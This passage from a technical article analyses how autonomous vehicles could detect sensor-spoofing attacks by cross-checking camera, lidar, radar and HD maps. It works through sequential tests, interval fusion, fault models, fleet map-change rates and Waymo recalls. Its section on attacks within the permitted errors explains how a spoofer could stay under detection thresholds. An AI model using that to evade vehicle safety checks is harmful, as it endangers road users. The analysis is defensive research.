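| 6 or more | 0.0003% | 0.00005 | 20,000 hours |

One false alarm per vehicle every 54 hours means one about every three minutes in a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, and under Baidu's flowchart each could take a working camera out of use. The rate also depends on whether the windows overlap. If the vehicle tests the last ten objects after every new one, four misses have more chances to fall within the same window, and a new false alarm begins about every 15 hours.

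The miss rate matters even more. If rain raises it from 5% to 10%, the chance of four or more misses in a window rises from 0.1% to 1.3%. The best pole detector that Missaoui and colleagues trained had a miss rate of 32%, and at that rate about 40% of windows would set off the alarm. So a single threshold will not work for every kind of object in every kind of weather.

A threshold of four would catch a crude attack almost every time. If the attack makes the camera miss 90% of objects, the chance of fewer than four misses in ten is about one in 100,000. But an attack that raises the miss rate only to 30%, perhaps because it affects a narrow range of directions, has a 35% chance of triggering the alarm in a given window.

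### Wald's sequential test

A fixed window can delay a decision unnecessarily, because after five misses in a row there is little reason to wait for the other five objects. Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) describes an alternative, the sequential test, which keeps a running score and stops as soon as the score reaches an upper or lower threshold.

Each observation changes the score by the logarithm of a ratio, namely how probable the observation is under attack divided by how probable it is without one. With miss rates of 90% and 5%, the steps are

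miss: ln(0.90/0.05) = ln 18 = +2.89

hit: ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25

The designer then chooses α, the acceptable probability of a false alarm in one test, and β, the acceptable probability of missing an attack. The test reports an attack when the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and clears the sensor when it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). Lauritzen (2004) derives these limits in *More on the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. With α = 0.000001 and β = 0.01, they are 13.8 and −4.6.

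Four straight misses bring the score to 11.6, and a fifth brings it to 14.5, over the upper limit. If one object is a hit, the test needs two more objects to pass that limit, because five misses and one hit give only 12.2. Two straight hits bring the score to −4.5, just short of the lower limit, so the test needs three to clear a sensor.

Coad (2020), in *Topics in the Design of Experiments*, gives a formula for the average length of the test. Here the formula gives 5.7 objects under attack and 2.3 without one. The second figure is too low, because clearing a sensor takes at least three hits. The formula assumes that the score stops exactly at a limit, but in practice the score jumps past it. Lauritzen calls this overshoot and considers it negligible in most interesting cases, but it is noticeable with steps this large. In this example, it makes the true probability of a false alarm about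 0.4 in a million instead of one in a million.

A healthy camera would pass each test after about 3.3 signs on average, so on the street with signs 200 metres apart it would complete about 54 tests an hour. With a nominal false-alarm probability of one in a million per test, that gives one false alarm in about 18,500 hours. To do as well, the count test needs a threshold of six misses and the sequential test needs five. Coad also states the Wald–Wolfowitz theorem, that no other test with error probabilities as low as the sequential test's needs fewer observations on average, with or without an attack.

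The theorem covers a choice between two exact miss rates, but an attacker can cause a different rate. At a miss rate of 44%, the score's expected gain from misses equals its expected loss from hits. If an attack causes a lower miss rate, the score drifts downwards and the test will usually clear the camera. If an engineer sets the test for a weaker attack, such as one with a 30% miss rate, each miss adds only 1.79 to the score and the test takes longer to reach a verdict.

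Detection can also take longer if an attack begins just after the sensors have matched the map: if two hits have left the score at −4.5, the test needs seven straight misses instead of five. Even five misses take up to 100 seconds when signs stand 200 metres apart. On a street with a mapped pole or sign every 20 metres, they would take 10 seconds, which is still too long to prevent the first hard braking for a false object two seconds ahead.

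### One lorry, five signs

Both tests treat misses as independent. If a lorry drives beside the vehicle and blocks the camera's view of five signs in a row, the sequential test adds 2.89 five times and reports an attack. It assigns the five misses a probability of 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million. But a single lorry caused all five, and on a busy road this may happen every day.

Even rare events of this kind can cause most false alarms. Suppose a lorry hides four of the ten objects in one window out of a hundred. The false alarm rate for a threshold of four is then at least 1%, ten times the calculated rate, however good the camera is.

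Spacing out the observations helps a little. At 10 metres per second, a camera that takes 20 images a second records one every half metre, so ten consecutive failures to see the same hidden sign are hardly independent. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, assume that images taken less than a metre apart are strongly correlated and that little correlation remains after 10 metres. They call this assumption ad hoc, and it would fail here because a lorry travelling at the vehicle's own speed can block the view for a kilometre.

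A better remedy is to count all the objects the lorry hides as one observation, or as none, if a sensor not under suspicion confirms the lorry is there.

Different sensors can also fail together. If the camera and the lidar each miss 5% of objects independently, both miss the same one 0.25% of the time. With a correlation of ρ between their errors, the probability is

p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

which comes to 3.1% when p is 0.05 and ρ is 0.6, more than twelve times as high. An engineer who had assumed independence would read far too much into a sign that both sensors missed.

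The value of 0.6 comes from Gottschalk and colleagues, who trained pairs of neural networks to classify small images. Even when the two networks differed in training data, architecture and starting weights, the correlation between their errors was close to 0.60. Special training could reduce the correlation to zero, but it made the networks less accurate. The networks did the same task on academic image sets, so the figure may be too high for a camera and a lidar. In another experiment, the researchers imitated different sensors by showing each network a different flat projection of a three-dimensional digit. This lowered the correlation more effectively, but the errors were still far from independent.

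### Intervals instead of probabilities

Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, avoids probabilities and instead treats each reading as an interval that contains the true value unless the sensor is faulty. If at most f of n sensors are faulty, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the intervals. The fusion interval runs from the lowest point that lies in at least n − f intervals to the highest such point.

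The camera puts the parked car 23.5 to 27.5 metres away, the lidar 24.9 to 25.1 and a spoofed radar 27.8 to 28.2. If at most one of the three sensors is faulty, the fusion interval is 24.9 to 25.1 metres, the only range that lies in two of their intervals. The radar's interval doesn't overlap it, so the radar must be faulty. Unlike the average in Motional's method, this result has not moved towards the false reading.

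If the camera is a little less precise, with an interval from 23.5 to 28.5 metres, its interval overlaps both of the others, and the fusion interval stretches from 24.9 to 28.2 metres. Either the lidar or the radar must be wrong, because their intervals do not overlap, but the readings are not enough to tell which. Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, works through a similar case with four sensors and gives a computer-checked proof that the fusion interval contains the true value as long as no more than f sensors are faulty. He also notes that a tiny shift in one reading can make the interval jump from narrow to wide, which could jolt whatever the interval controls.

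Marzullo's guarantees weaken as more sensors become faulty. When at least half the sensors may be faulty, the fusion interval can be wider than any single sensor's interval. If a faulty sensor can also return an absurdly wide interval undetected, the fusion interval's width is bounded only if fewer than a third of the sensors are faulty.

Most of Marzullo's analysis assumes that a faulty sensor stays faulty, though he acknowledges that a real sensor may fail briefly and then "heal". A check that treats every disjoint interval as an attack would exclude a camera because of a flash of glare.

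### The transient fault model

Park, Ivanov and colleagues (2015), in *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults*, build brief faults into the definition of a healthy sensor. Each sensor i has three parameters:

- an error bound εᵢ, so that a reading is faulty if it differs from the true value by more than εᵢ;
- a window of wᵢ consecutive readings;
- a number eᵢ of faulty readings that the sensor may produce in any such window.

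A sensor that stays within its allowance has only transient faults. One that exceeds it counts as attacked, although the cause could equally be permanent damage.

Nobody knows the true value during a drive, so the method works from comparisons between pairs of sensors. Two sensors are weakly inconsistent at a given moment if at least one of them gives a faulty reading. Park and colleagues' first lemma provides a way to tell:

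if |yᵢ − yⱼ| > εᵢ + εⱼ, then sensors i and j are weakly inconsistent

Here yᵢ and yⱼ are the two readings. If each reading is within its own error bound ε of the true value, they can differ by at most the sum of the two bounds.

Two sensors are strongly inconsistent if at least one of them has exceeded its allowance. By the second lemma, this must be so if the number of weak inconsistencies during the shorter of the two windows is greater than eᵢ + eⱼ. Each weak inconsistency requires at least one faulty reading, and two sensors within their allowances could produce at most eᵢ + eⱼ faulty readings between them. (The published proof has "at least" in one place where it needs "more than", but the lemma holds.)

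The method raises an alarm as soon as any pair of sensors becomes strongly inconsistent. It then needs another rule to decide which sensor is under attack. Suppose at most a of the n sensors are under attack, where a is less than n − 1. Any sensor that is strongly inconsistent with more than a others must be under attack, because otherwise all those others would be, which would exceed the limit of a.

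The method does not require errors to be independent or to follow a particular distribution. If the parameters are right, it cannot raise a false alarm. But the error allowances can be so large that the method never detects anything. This happens when eᵢ + eⱼ is at least as large as the shorter window for every pair of sensors, because allowed errors could then explain disagreement in every round.

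### The tests on the LandShark robot

Park and colleagues tried this on the LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle that measures its speed with a rotation sensor (encoder) on a left wheel, another on a right wheel, and GPS. To set the parameters, they drove it in straight lines at 1 metre per second over grass, asphalt and snow for four minutes, which gave 2,400 readings from each sensor. The wheels sometimes slipped on the snow, which caused real transient faults.

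For each window length, they plotted the largest share of faulty readings against the error bound. As the bound shrinks, the share rises slowly while only occasional bad readings fall outside it, then steeply once ordinary noise does too. They chose the bound at the bend in the curve. With a window of 50 readings, the GPS had an error bound of 0.19 metres per second and 9 permitted faults, and the left encoder had 0.195 metres per second and 11. The two sensors therefore become strongly inconsistent when their speeds differ by more than 0.385 metres per second in more than 20 of 50 readings. At ten readings a second, that takes at least 2.1 seconds.

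The test data came from 17 further runs of about 50 seconds each, to which the team added simulated attacks on one sensor at a time. A bias attack added a constant 0.8 metres per second, a random attack added between 0 and 0.8, and a greedy attack used the other readings to make the fusion interval as wide as possible. For comparison, the team ran a detector based on Marzullo's method, which reports any sensor whose interval does not touch the fusion interval. The figures are the share of tests that raised an alarm.

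| Detector | No attack (false alarms) | Bias attack | Random attack | Greedy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval fusion | 0.06% | 62.74% | 4.91% | 0% |
| Window of 10 | 0.64% | 99.74% | 36.10% | 0.48% |
| Window of 50 | 0% | 100% | 93.30% | 0% |
| Window of 200 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Interval fusion did badly because it does not allow for transient faults. Its error bounds had to be wide enough to cover every bad reading in the training data, up to 0.48 metres per second for the GPS, so a sizeable attack could stay within them. Longer windows reduced false alarms and improved detection, but delayed the alarm somewhat.

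The zero false alarm rates for the two longer windows are weak evidence, because the 17 runs add up to only about 14 minutes of driving. When a test period passes with no events, a standard 95% upper limit on the rate is about three divided by the length of the period, which here allows as many as 13 false alarms an hour. The bias attack was also very large for a robot moving at roughly 1 metre per second. Still, the experiment shows that counting disagreements over time separates slipping wheels from a large, persistent deception far better than judging each moment by itself.

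The greedy attack escaped detection almost completely. In *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults* (2017), a longer version of the work, Park and colleagues simulated 200 systems with 15 sensors each, seven of them under attack. Some versions of the detector could catch the greedy attack in these simulations, most likely because a false reading had to stay consistent with many more sensors. A vehicle with one camera, one lidar and one radar is much closer to the LandShark in number of sensors.

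In a follow-up, *Adaptive Transient Fault Model for Sensor Attack Detection*, Jo, Park and colleagues showed that a detector can miss an attack if its error bounds are too wide. They used a smaller robot, the Jackal, whose speed sensors were noisier at higher speeds. While it drove at 0.4 metres per second, they added a bias of 0.22 metres per second to the GPS. With the bounds for 1 metre per second, the encoder and GPS could differ by up to 0.24 metres per second before they counted as inconsistent, so the detector missed the attack. With the bounds for the lower speed, the limit was 0.15 metres per second, and the detector quickly found the attack.

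A cross-check on fixed objects could allow more disagreement in fog than in clear weather. But an attacker who could influence how the vehicle decides that there is fog could then get the looser limits applied.

### From speeds to yes-or-no reports

Park and colleagues' sensors all measure one number, but a cross-check on fixed objects mostly tests whether an object is present. Their method adapts easily if each sensor reports "present" or "absent" for a given place, a wrong answer counts as a faulty report, and the matching test applies the error bound. If two sensors disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so every disagreement is a weak inconsistency.

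Suppose the camera may be wrong twice in ten rounds, the lidar once and the radar four times. The second lemma then gives these limits:

| Pair | Permitted errors together | Strongly inconsistent from |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | 2 + 1 = 3 | 4 disagreements in 10 |
| Lidar and radar | 1 + 4 = 5 | 6 disagreements in 10 |
| Camera and radar | 2 + 4 = 6 | 7 disagreements in 10 |

In the street, the lidar detects a car 20 metres ahead, while the camera and radar detect an empty lane. If each round lasts a tenth of a second, the camera and lidar become strongly inconsistent after 0.4 seconds, and the lidar and radar after 0.6 seconds. The camera and radar agree throughout. The vehicle has two seconds to respond, so this would be soon enough to be useful.

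However, a sensor that makes an error at one place tends to repeat it in later rounds. A radar whose software filters out stationary returns will miss the parked car in all ten rounds, and the method will wrongly flag the radar as under attack. The allowances therefore have to come from similar recordings that follow single objects over consecutive rounds, and they may be much larger than an average miss rate suggests.

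The lorry causes the same difficulty. Independence no longer matters, but the allowance has to cover the worst case without spoofing. If the lorry hides five signs out of ten from the camera while the lidar on the roof detects them all, the pair exceeds its limit of three and raises a false alarm. The engineer can raise the camera's allowance to five, but the camera and lidar then need seven disagreements to raise an alarm instead of four. If the radar's allowance also rises to five, the camera and radar can never become strongly inconsistent.

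An ordinary camera also has no firm upper limit on its errors. By the binomial calculation, a camera with a 5% miss rate exceeds an allowance of two errors in 1.2% of windows. The guarantee of no false alarms therefore holds only while errors stay within the allowances. Realistic allowances would have to come from long records of disagreement without an attack, including the share caused by outdated maps.

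### Which sensor is at fault

If at most one of the three sensors is under attack, a majority vote over time can identify it. In the street example, the lidar is strongly inconsistent with both the camera and the radar. If the lidar were sound, both of the others would have to be under attack, which the assumption rules out. So the lidar is the sensor under attack, which is the opposite of what Baidu's flowchart concludes.

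An alarm does not always identify the impaired sensor. If the false car appears in only five rounds out of ten, the lidar and camera disagree more often than their limit allows, but the lidar and radar do not, because the radar's large allowance could explain all five disagreements. Either the camera or the lidar is then probably impaired, but the vehicle cannot determine which.

The vote fails when the attacker deceives two sensors consistently. Suppose the camera and lidar both report the false car, while the radar correctly reports an empty lane. After seven rounds, the camera and lidar agree with each other, and the radar is strongly inconsistent with both. The rule therefore classifies the radar as the sensor under attack, so the vehicle excludes the only correct sensor and brakes for the false car.

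If two of three sensors may be under attack, comparing them in pairs cannot identify which are false, as Park and colleagues note in their 2017 paper. The same pattern of disagreement fits both a false radar and a false camera and lidar. *Adaptive Fault Detection exploiting Redundancy with Uncertainties in Space and Time* (2019) gives the general requirement. Identifying k faulty sources takes at least 2k + 1 comparable ones, or 3k + 1 for Byzantine faults, in which a faulty source may behave in any way, including sending different data to different recipients. Two consistent false sensors therefore require at least five sources. Adding two cameras would bring the total to five, but a single projected image might deceive all three cameras.

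Even without an attack, the majority can be wrong, because the transient fault model allows two sensors to err in the same round. For the LandShark with a window of 50 readings, Park and colleagues calculated that two or more of the three sensors could be faulty in up to 15 rounds without any sensor exceeding its allowed number of faults. The most they observed was three such rounds. A vote over many rounds is therefore much safer than a vote on a single round.

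### The map as a fourth source

If an object is on the HD map, the map provides a fourth report, which always lists the object as present. With four sources, the rule can allow for two false ones, but it then identifies a source as false only if that source is strongly inconsistent with all three others.

If an attack hides signs from the lidar alone, the lidar disagrees with the camera, the radar and the map, and the rule identifies it. If the attack hides them from both the camera and the lidar, those two disagree with the radar and the map. This even split produces an alarm, but the rule cannot identify which sensors were attacked. That is still better than using the three sensors without a map, where the rule would have wrongly identified the working radar.

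When a council has removed several signs, the camera, lidar and radar all disagree with the map, and the rule correctly identifies the map as wrong. But an attack that hid the signs from all three sensors would produce the same disagreement, and the vehicle would then treat a correct map as wrong.

The map is an independent source only if the vehicle can locate itself on it without the suspect sensor. If an attack on the lidar shifts the vehicle's estimated position, the lidar and the map may agree with each other, and the camera will seem to be at fault. Map errors also last far longer than transient faults, because a removed sign causes a disagreement on every pass until someone updates the map. Ten outdated entries on one rebuilt street can therefore produce more disagreements at once than any reasonable alarm threshold allows.

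The map usually can't help check an unmapped object, because a missing entry doesn't mean that nothing is there. The exception is when the camera can see a mapped object behind the reported one. Suppose the false car stood a metre further to the right, on the line from the camera to the speed-limit sign. If the camera can still read the sign, and the map places the sign 40 metres away, then nothing solid stands at 20 metres on that line. The map supplies the distance that the camera can't measure, so the camera's view of an empty lane becomes positive evidence against the lidar's report.

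### Attacks within the permitted errors

An attacker who knows the allowances can stay within them. Park and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2015 paper and leave such attacks for later work. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), a paper on industrial control systems, criticizes the method for not considering an attacker who imitates a transient fault.

An attacker can cause more errors than a sensor's own allowance permits. The lidar is allowed only one error in ten rounds, but the camera and lidar don't become strongly inconsistent until their fourth disagreement. On a clear day the camera makes no errors, so the attacker can use the camera's allowance too and make the lidar report a false car in three of every ten rounds without setting off an alarm. By spoofing the radar, which has the largest allowance, the attacker can make a false car appear in five.

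The driving software accepts an object only after a certain number of rounds, so three may or may not be enough to make the vehicle brake. The limit protects even less if the rounds are separate mapped objects rather than moments in time. An attacker may want to hide only one stop sign in ten, which uses up a single error.

Park and colleagues (2017) limit the harm from attacks of this kind instead of trying to detect them. They carry the fusion intervals from earlier rounds forward to the present, using what they know about how fast the robot's speed can change, and fuse them again. The result is guaranteed to contain the true speed, and its width stays bounded if fewer than half the rounds in the window are wrong.

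The equivalent rule for a false car would accept an object only if it appears in more than half of the last ten rounds. Three false rounds would then have no effect. But a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van also appears suddenly, and the vehicle would need six rounds to accept that the pedestrian was there. At ten rounds a second, that would take 0.6 seconds, and a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second would travel 6 metres in that time.

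## Fleet observations: how often map, sensors and road disagree without an attacker

The more often roads change, the more likely it is that a missing sign means an old map rather than an attack. In *Trust, but Verify*, Lambert and Hays (2021) report the most direct public measurement of these changes. While at the self-driving company Argo AI, they searched thousands of hours of fleet data, recorded over more than nine months, for places where the road no longer matched the HD map.

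### How Lambert and Hays counted changes

Three independent panels of reviewers identified, confirmed and classified the changes. The published dataset has 1,043 recordings from six US cities, with an average length of about 54 seconds. More than 200 of the recordings contain a real change.

To estimate how often roads change, Lambert and Hays divided each city into tiles 30 metres square and analysed five months of fleet data. They divided the number of tiles where the fleet observed a change by the number of tiles it entered. The result was about 5.5 in 100,000, or one change for every 18,124 tiles entered. They also calculated what share of each city's distinct tiles changed during the five months:

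| City | Changed tiles per 1,000 (tiles visited at least five times) | Changed tiles per 1,000 (tiles visited at least once) |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Detroit | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Washington, D.C. | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Miami | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Austin | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Palo Alto | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The figures in the last column are lower because a fleet that visits a tile only once is unlikely to detect a change there. Pittsburgh had almost ten times as many changes as Palo Alto.

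The count covers only lane geometry and crosswalks on ordinary city streets. Lambert and Hays left out temporary works, such as lanes closed with cones or barriers, because they think the vehicle's own object detection should handle them. They also left out changes to traffic signs and did not count poles, although signs and poles are the objects a static-object check would use most. Most of the changes in the dataset are repainted lane markings, which radar can't confirm.

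### One changed tile every 540 kilometres

If a vehicle drives 30 metres for each tile it enters, it covers 18,124 tiles in about 540 kilometres. At 10 metres per second, it would enter a changed tile about once every 15 hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles would enter one roughly every 54 seconds.

This conversion assumes that other vehicles drive on similar streets, and that the reviewers found every change. Any change they missed would shorten the true distance. Changes also come in clusters. A repainted street 300 metres long covers ten tiles, so a vehicle might drive thousands of kilometres without a mismatch and then meet ten in half a minute.

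The least certain assumption is how quickly the operator corrects its map. The per-entry figure is far lower than the five-month figures, probably because the fleet entered many tiles repeatedly and each change counted in only a few of those entries. For example, if the fleet entered every tile 100 times and counted each change once, 5.5 changed tiles per 1,000 would become 5.5 per 100,000 entries.

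A vehicle with an old map would meet the same changes on every pass. If it drove evenly over Pittsburgh's tiles with a five-month-old map, and 6.8 of every 1,000 tiles had changed, it would meet a changed tile about every 4.4 kilometres. In Palo Alto the distance would be about 43 kilometres. The figure of 540 kilometres is therefore only a rough guide, and only for an operator that corrects its map promptly.

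Lambert and Hays extend their rate to all driving in the United States and get about 9.5 billion encounters a year. They call this an upper bound because they assume that highways change as often as city streets.

### Finding the changes automatically

Lambert and Hays also trained neural networks to judge whether the map still matched the camera images. Real changes were too rare to train on, so they altered correct maps, for instance by deleting a crosswalk or adding a bike lane, and kept the real changes for testing. The best network had a mean accuracy of 84% in validation but only 73% on the test set, where it recognised 72% of the changed scenes and 74% of the unchanged ones.

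With changes this rare, most reports would be false at that accuracy. If the network judged each of 18,124 tiles once, it would have a 72% chance of finding the one that had changed, and it would wrongly flag about 4,700 others. Only about one report in 6,500 would be correct. Lambert and Hays acknowledge that such a model is still far from accurate enough to use on a vehicle.

One version of the network laid the map over the camera image at the start and recognised 60% of the changed scenes, while another processed the map and image separately, combined them only near the end, and recognised 13%. A cross-check must keep the reports from each source separate, so it can lose the fine detail that reveals a change.

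A crosswalk that has been removed from the road and one hidden behind a bus are both absent from the camera image. Lambert and Hays, like Missaoui and colleagues, used lidar depth to tell the two apart, so spoofed lidar data could mislead both methods.

### The missing figures for signs and poles

There appears to be no comparable public measurement for signs or poles. Newer research on map changes still relies on Lambert and Hays's recordings; *RTMap* (2025), for example, uses them to test a system that updates its map as it drives. *SceneEdited* (2025) describes datasets for the geometric layers of HD maps as rare and often restricted. Planned updates to *WHU-Road3D* (2026), a dataset of Chinese city streets and expressways, would add new images and revised maps every four years. These could eventually provide a rate of change, but they would be too far apart to show how out of date a map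 becomes within months.

Cost is one reason maps go out of date. Dedicated survey vehicles are expensive, so many map companies pay ordinary drivers to collect data. *Recruiting Heterogeneous Crowdsource Vehicles for Updating a High-definition Map* (2026) says even crowdsourcing can be "prohibitively expensive" when a map covers a wide area and needs frequent updates.

In *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping*, Badibanga Kalenda, Bonnifait and Mittet (2026) simulated fleets of 5 to 50 vehicles that keep a map of traffic signs up to date. They note that signs change, for example when a speed limit changes, but don't say how often. They say a front camera typically misses about 10% of signs, has a false positive rate of about 2%, and recognises the type of sign correctly 95% of the time.

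These errors matter more than map changes when a check judges one sensor at a time. If the 10% miss rate applies to a whole pass by a sign, not just to a single image, an alarm set at four misses in ten would go off falsely about every four hours in the earlier example with signs 200 metres apart, compared with 15 hours between changed tiles. The simulation also draws each miss at random, so it leaves out cases such as a lorry hiding five signs in a row.

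### When every sensor contradicts the map

Suppose the map lists a speed-limit sign, and the camera, lidar and radar all have a clear view of the place and detect nothing there. Either the sign has gone, or a consistent multi-sensor attack is hiding it. If a is the rate of such attacks and c is the rate of real changes, both per kilometre, then Bayes' rule gives

P(attack | all sensors contradict the map) = a / (a + c)

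This assumes that the sensors would respond the same way to a real change as to an attack, and it ignores every other explanation. Lacking a figure for signs, we take c to be Lambert and Hays's one change in 540 kilometres. Nobody knows a, so the table uses several values and shows how many attacks each would mean for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo's vehicles were covering about 4 million miles (6.4 million kilometres) a week in December 2026, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

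| Assumed rate of consistent attacks | Attacks on a fleet of Waymo's size | Probability that the mismatch is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| One in 3,000 km | 2,100 a week | 15% |
| One in 30,000 km | 210 a week | 1.8% |
| One in 300,000 km | 21 a week | 0.18% |
| One in 3 million km | 2 a week | 0.018% |
| One in 30 million km | 1 every five weeks | 0.0018% |

Even with 210 attacks a week, fewer than one mismatch in 50 would come from an attack. With one attack every 300,000 kilometres, a vehicle that stopped at every such mismatch would make about 550 needless stops for each attack it caught. If missing signs were as common as changed tiles, each vehicle that followed Baidu's flowchart literally would exclude all its sensors and stop every 15 hours.

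A mismatch would be more likely to come from an attack if signs change less often than road markings. With a tenth of the assumed rate of change, one attack in 30,000 kilometres would account for 15% of mismatches instead of 1.8%. But several innocent causes make an attack a less likely explanation. Lambert and Hays write that temporary changes are far more frequent in cities than permanent ones. Sensors can also miss the same sign by chance. If three sensors each missed 10% of signs independently, all three would miss one sign in 1,000, or one every 200 kilometres with signs 200 metres apart.

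How often a new object appears without an attack depends on the type of object. A new speed-limit sign is about as unusual as a removed one, but parked cars are common and no map lists them. An unmapped car at the kerb is therefore almost no evidence of an attack when camera, lidar and radar all report it.

Even when an attack is unlikely, the vehicle may sometimes be safer trusting the map over its sensors. If the sensors don't detect a mapped stop sign, stopping there anyway usually delays the vehicle by a few seconds, whereas driving past a sign that an attacker has hidden could cause a crash. The vehicle could obey the map, report the mismatch to its operator and keep using all its sensors.

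Checking again a day later provides better evidence, because a removed sign is still missing the next day, while an attack normally lasts only as long as the attacker keeps it up. Suppose 99% of real changes and 1% of attacks are still in place a day later. If the next vehicle then finds the sign where the map shows it, the odds of an attack rise 99-fold, and a probability of 1.8% becomes 64%. If the sign is still missing, the odds fall by the same factor. Overnight roadworks also disappear by morning, so the operator would first have to rule those out.

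Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues describe a system that could collect this evidence. When one vehicle reports a change, the operator asks every vehicle that passes the place to send its observations until the new map entry is reliable enough. An attacker might try to tamper with the map by sending false reports to such a system.

### When the sensors contradict each other

The camera, lidar and radar should agree on whether a sign is there, even if it has been removed since the map was made. If the camera and radar detect an object that the lidar misses, an outdated map can't be the whole explanation.

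A single disagreement between sensors is still weak evidence of an attack, because sensors miss objects far more often than roads change. Repeated disagreements are stronger evidence, because a healthy lidar that misses one sign will usually detect the next. Repeated mismatches with the map don't add up in the same way, because a vehicle that passes the site of a removed sign 100 times collects little more evidence about a possible attack after the first few days.

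Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that someone is attacking the lidar on a given tile of road. As in the sequential test example, the lidar misses 90% of signs under attack and 5% otherwise. Each time it misses a sign that the camera and radar both detect, the odds of an attack are multiplied by 18. Five such misses in a row raise the probability from one in a million to 65%, and a sixth raises it to 97%. One attack per million tiles is one per 30,000 kilometres, and at that rate only 1.8% of unanimous mismatches with the map came from an attack.

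This again assumes that the misses are independent. If something ordinary, such as a lorry, hides five signs in a row from the lidar on one stretch in 10,000, the probability of an attack after five misses drops from 65% to 0.6%. But the check can discount misses behind a lorry that the other sensors confirm. It could also recognise dirt on the lidar's window, which would spoil the view in the same direction wherever the vehicle went. It has no comparable way to tell a removed sign from one that an attack hides from every sensor, since both leave the same empty place in all the sensor data.

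### Poles, gates and chains

Vehicles in service have also hit fixed objects without any sign of an attack. On 21 May 2024 a Waymo vehicle with no passengers was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix when it struck a wooden utility pole. Waymo issued a recall, updating the software and map of 672 vehicles it owned.

Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision:

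- the pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface;
- the perception software gave the pole a low "damage score";
- the pole was in the vehicle's intended path;
- there was nothing else near the pole that the vehicle would have avoided.

Waymo left the form's field for the cause blank, but told The Robot Report that the recall addressed "a mapping and software issue". A cross-check would probably not have raised an alarm. The software must have detected the pole in order to score it, so the error was in how it assessed the pole. The map omitted an edge, and a check that only goes through mapped objects cannot test for an edge that is missing from the map.

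In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 vehicles over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. It had already updated the whole fleet by then. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024 and nine more between February and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo attributed them to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded, and again gave no further cause.

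A chain across a driveway is hard to cross-check because, like a thin pole, it may return only a few lidar points, and the map may not list it. If the camera detects the chain and the lidar doesn't, the disagreement looks the same as an attack that hides the chain from the lidar. The filing does not break down the 16 collisions by sensor, so readers cannot tell how many involved such a disagreement.

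Both recalls were connected to a wider investigation that NHTSA opened in May 2024 over incidents that included collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. NHTSA closed it in July 2025 without further action, citing the two recalls, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). By then it had gathered 367 reports, of which 109 involved crashes and one involved an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

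### Closed lanes in 2026

Waymo's 2026 recalls over fixed objects concerned roadworks, a kind of change that Lambert and Hays left out. On two days in April, six of its vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on Phoenix freeways. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo says the system gave too much priority to other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo updated the software in June and changed its operations to identify planned works better.

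The problem returned in the autumn, with eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The last three came days after a software update meant to reduce such incidents (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). California barred Waymo's vehicles from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and was still working on a remedy in late November (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*).

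Cones are not on the map, so a static-object check would only compare the sensors' detections of them. If every sensor detects the cones but the software misinterprets them, the check passes. A map layer with current roadworks would help more, because the vehicle would have data on the closure before reaching it.

The incidents in May also make it harder to rely on other vehicles for confirmation. Seven vehicles made the same kind of error on the same day. Vehicles with the same sensors and software can fail in the same way, so seven matching reports may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

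### The record of attacks in service

Public reports seem to contain no confirmed case of anyone spoofing the sensors of an automated vehicle in public service, though researchers have demonstrated many attacks. Laskov (2026), in *Fooling and blinding self-driving cars in different ways*, recommends a survey of them by Sandeep Gupta and Roberto Passerone, with examples such as using a flashlight to turn a 30 km/h sign into an 80 km/h one. Waymo's filings on poles, gates and construction zones do not mention a map-based check for spoofing. This is weak evidence that Waymo has no such check, because a recall filing describes a defect and its remedy, and an operator may want to keep its defences secret.

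The distance driven puts some limit on how common recognised attacks can be. According to Stumpf, Waymo's vehicles have driven more than 270 million miles (about 430 million kilometres) without a driver. With no confirmed attack over that distance, the rule used earlier for the LandShark robot gives a 95% upper limit of about one attack per 145 million kilometres. Even if attacks were that common and all of them deceived every sensor at once, only about one in 270,000 unanimous mismatches with the map would be an attack.

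But that limit covers only attacks that somebody recognised and made public. A false object that lasts two seconds may leave no trace except an unexplained hard braking, which engineers could easily attribute to a radar ghost or a software fault. If only one attack in 100 were recognised and made public, the limit would be one attack per 1.45 million kilometres, or about four a week for a fleet of Waymo's current size. An operator that doesn't compare its sensors' separate outputs may be unable to recognise the other 99.

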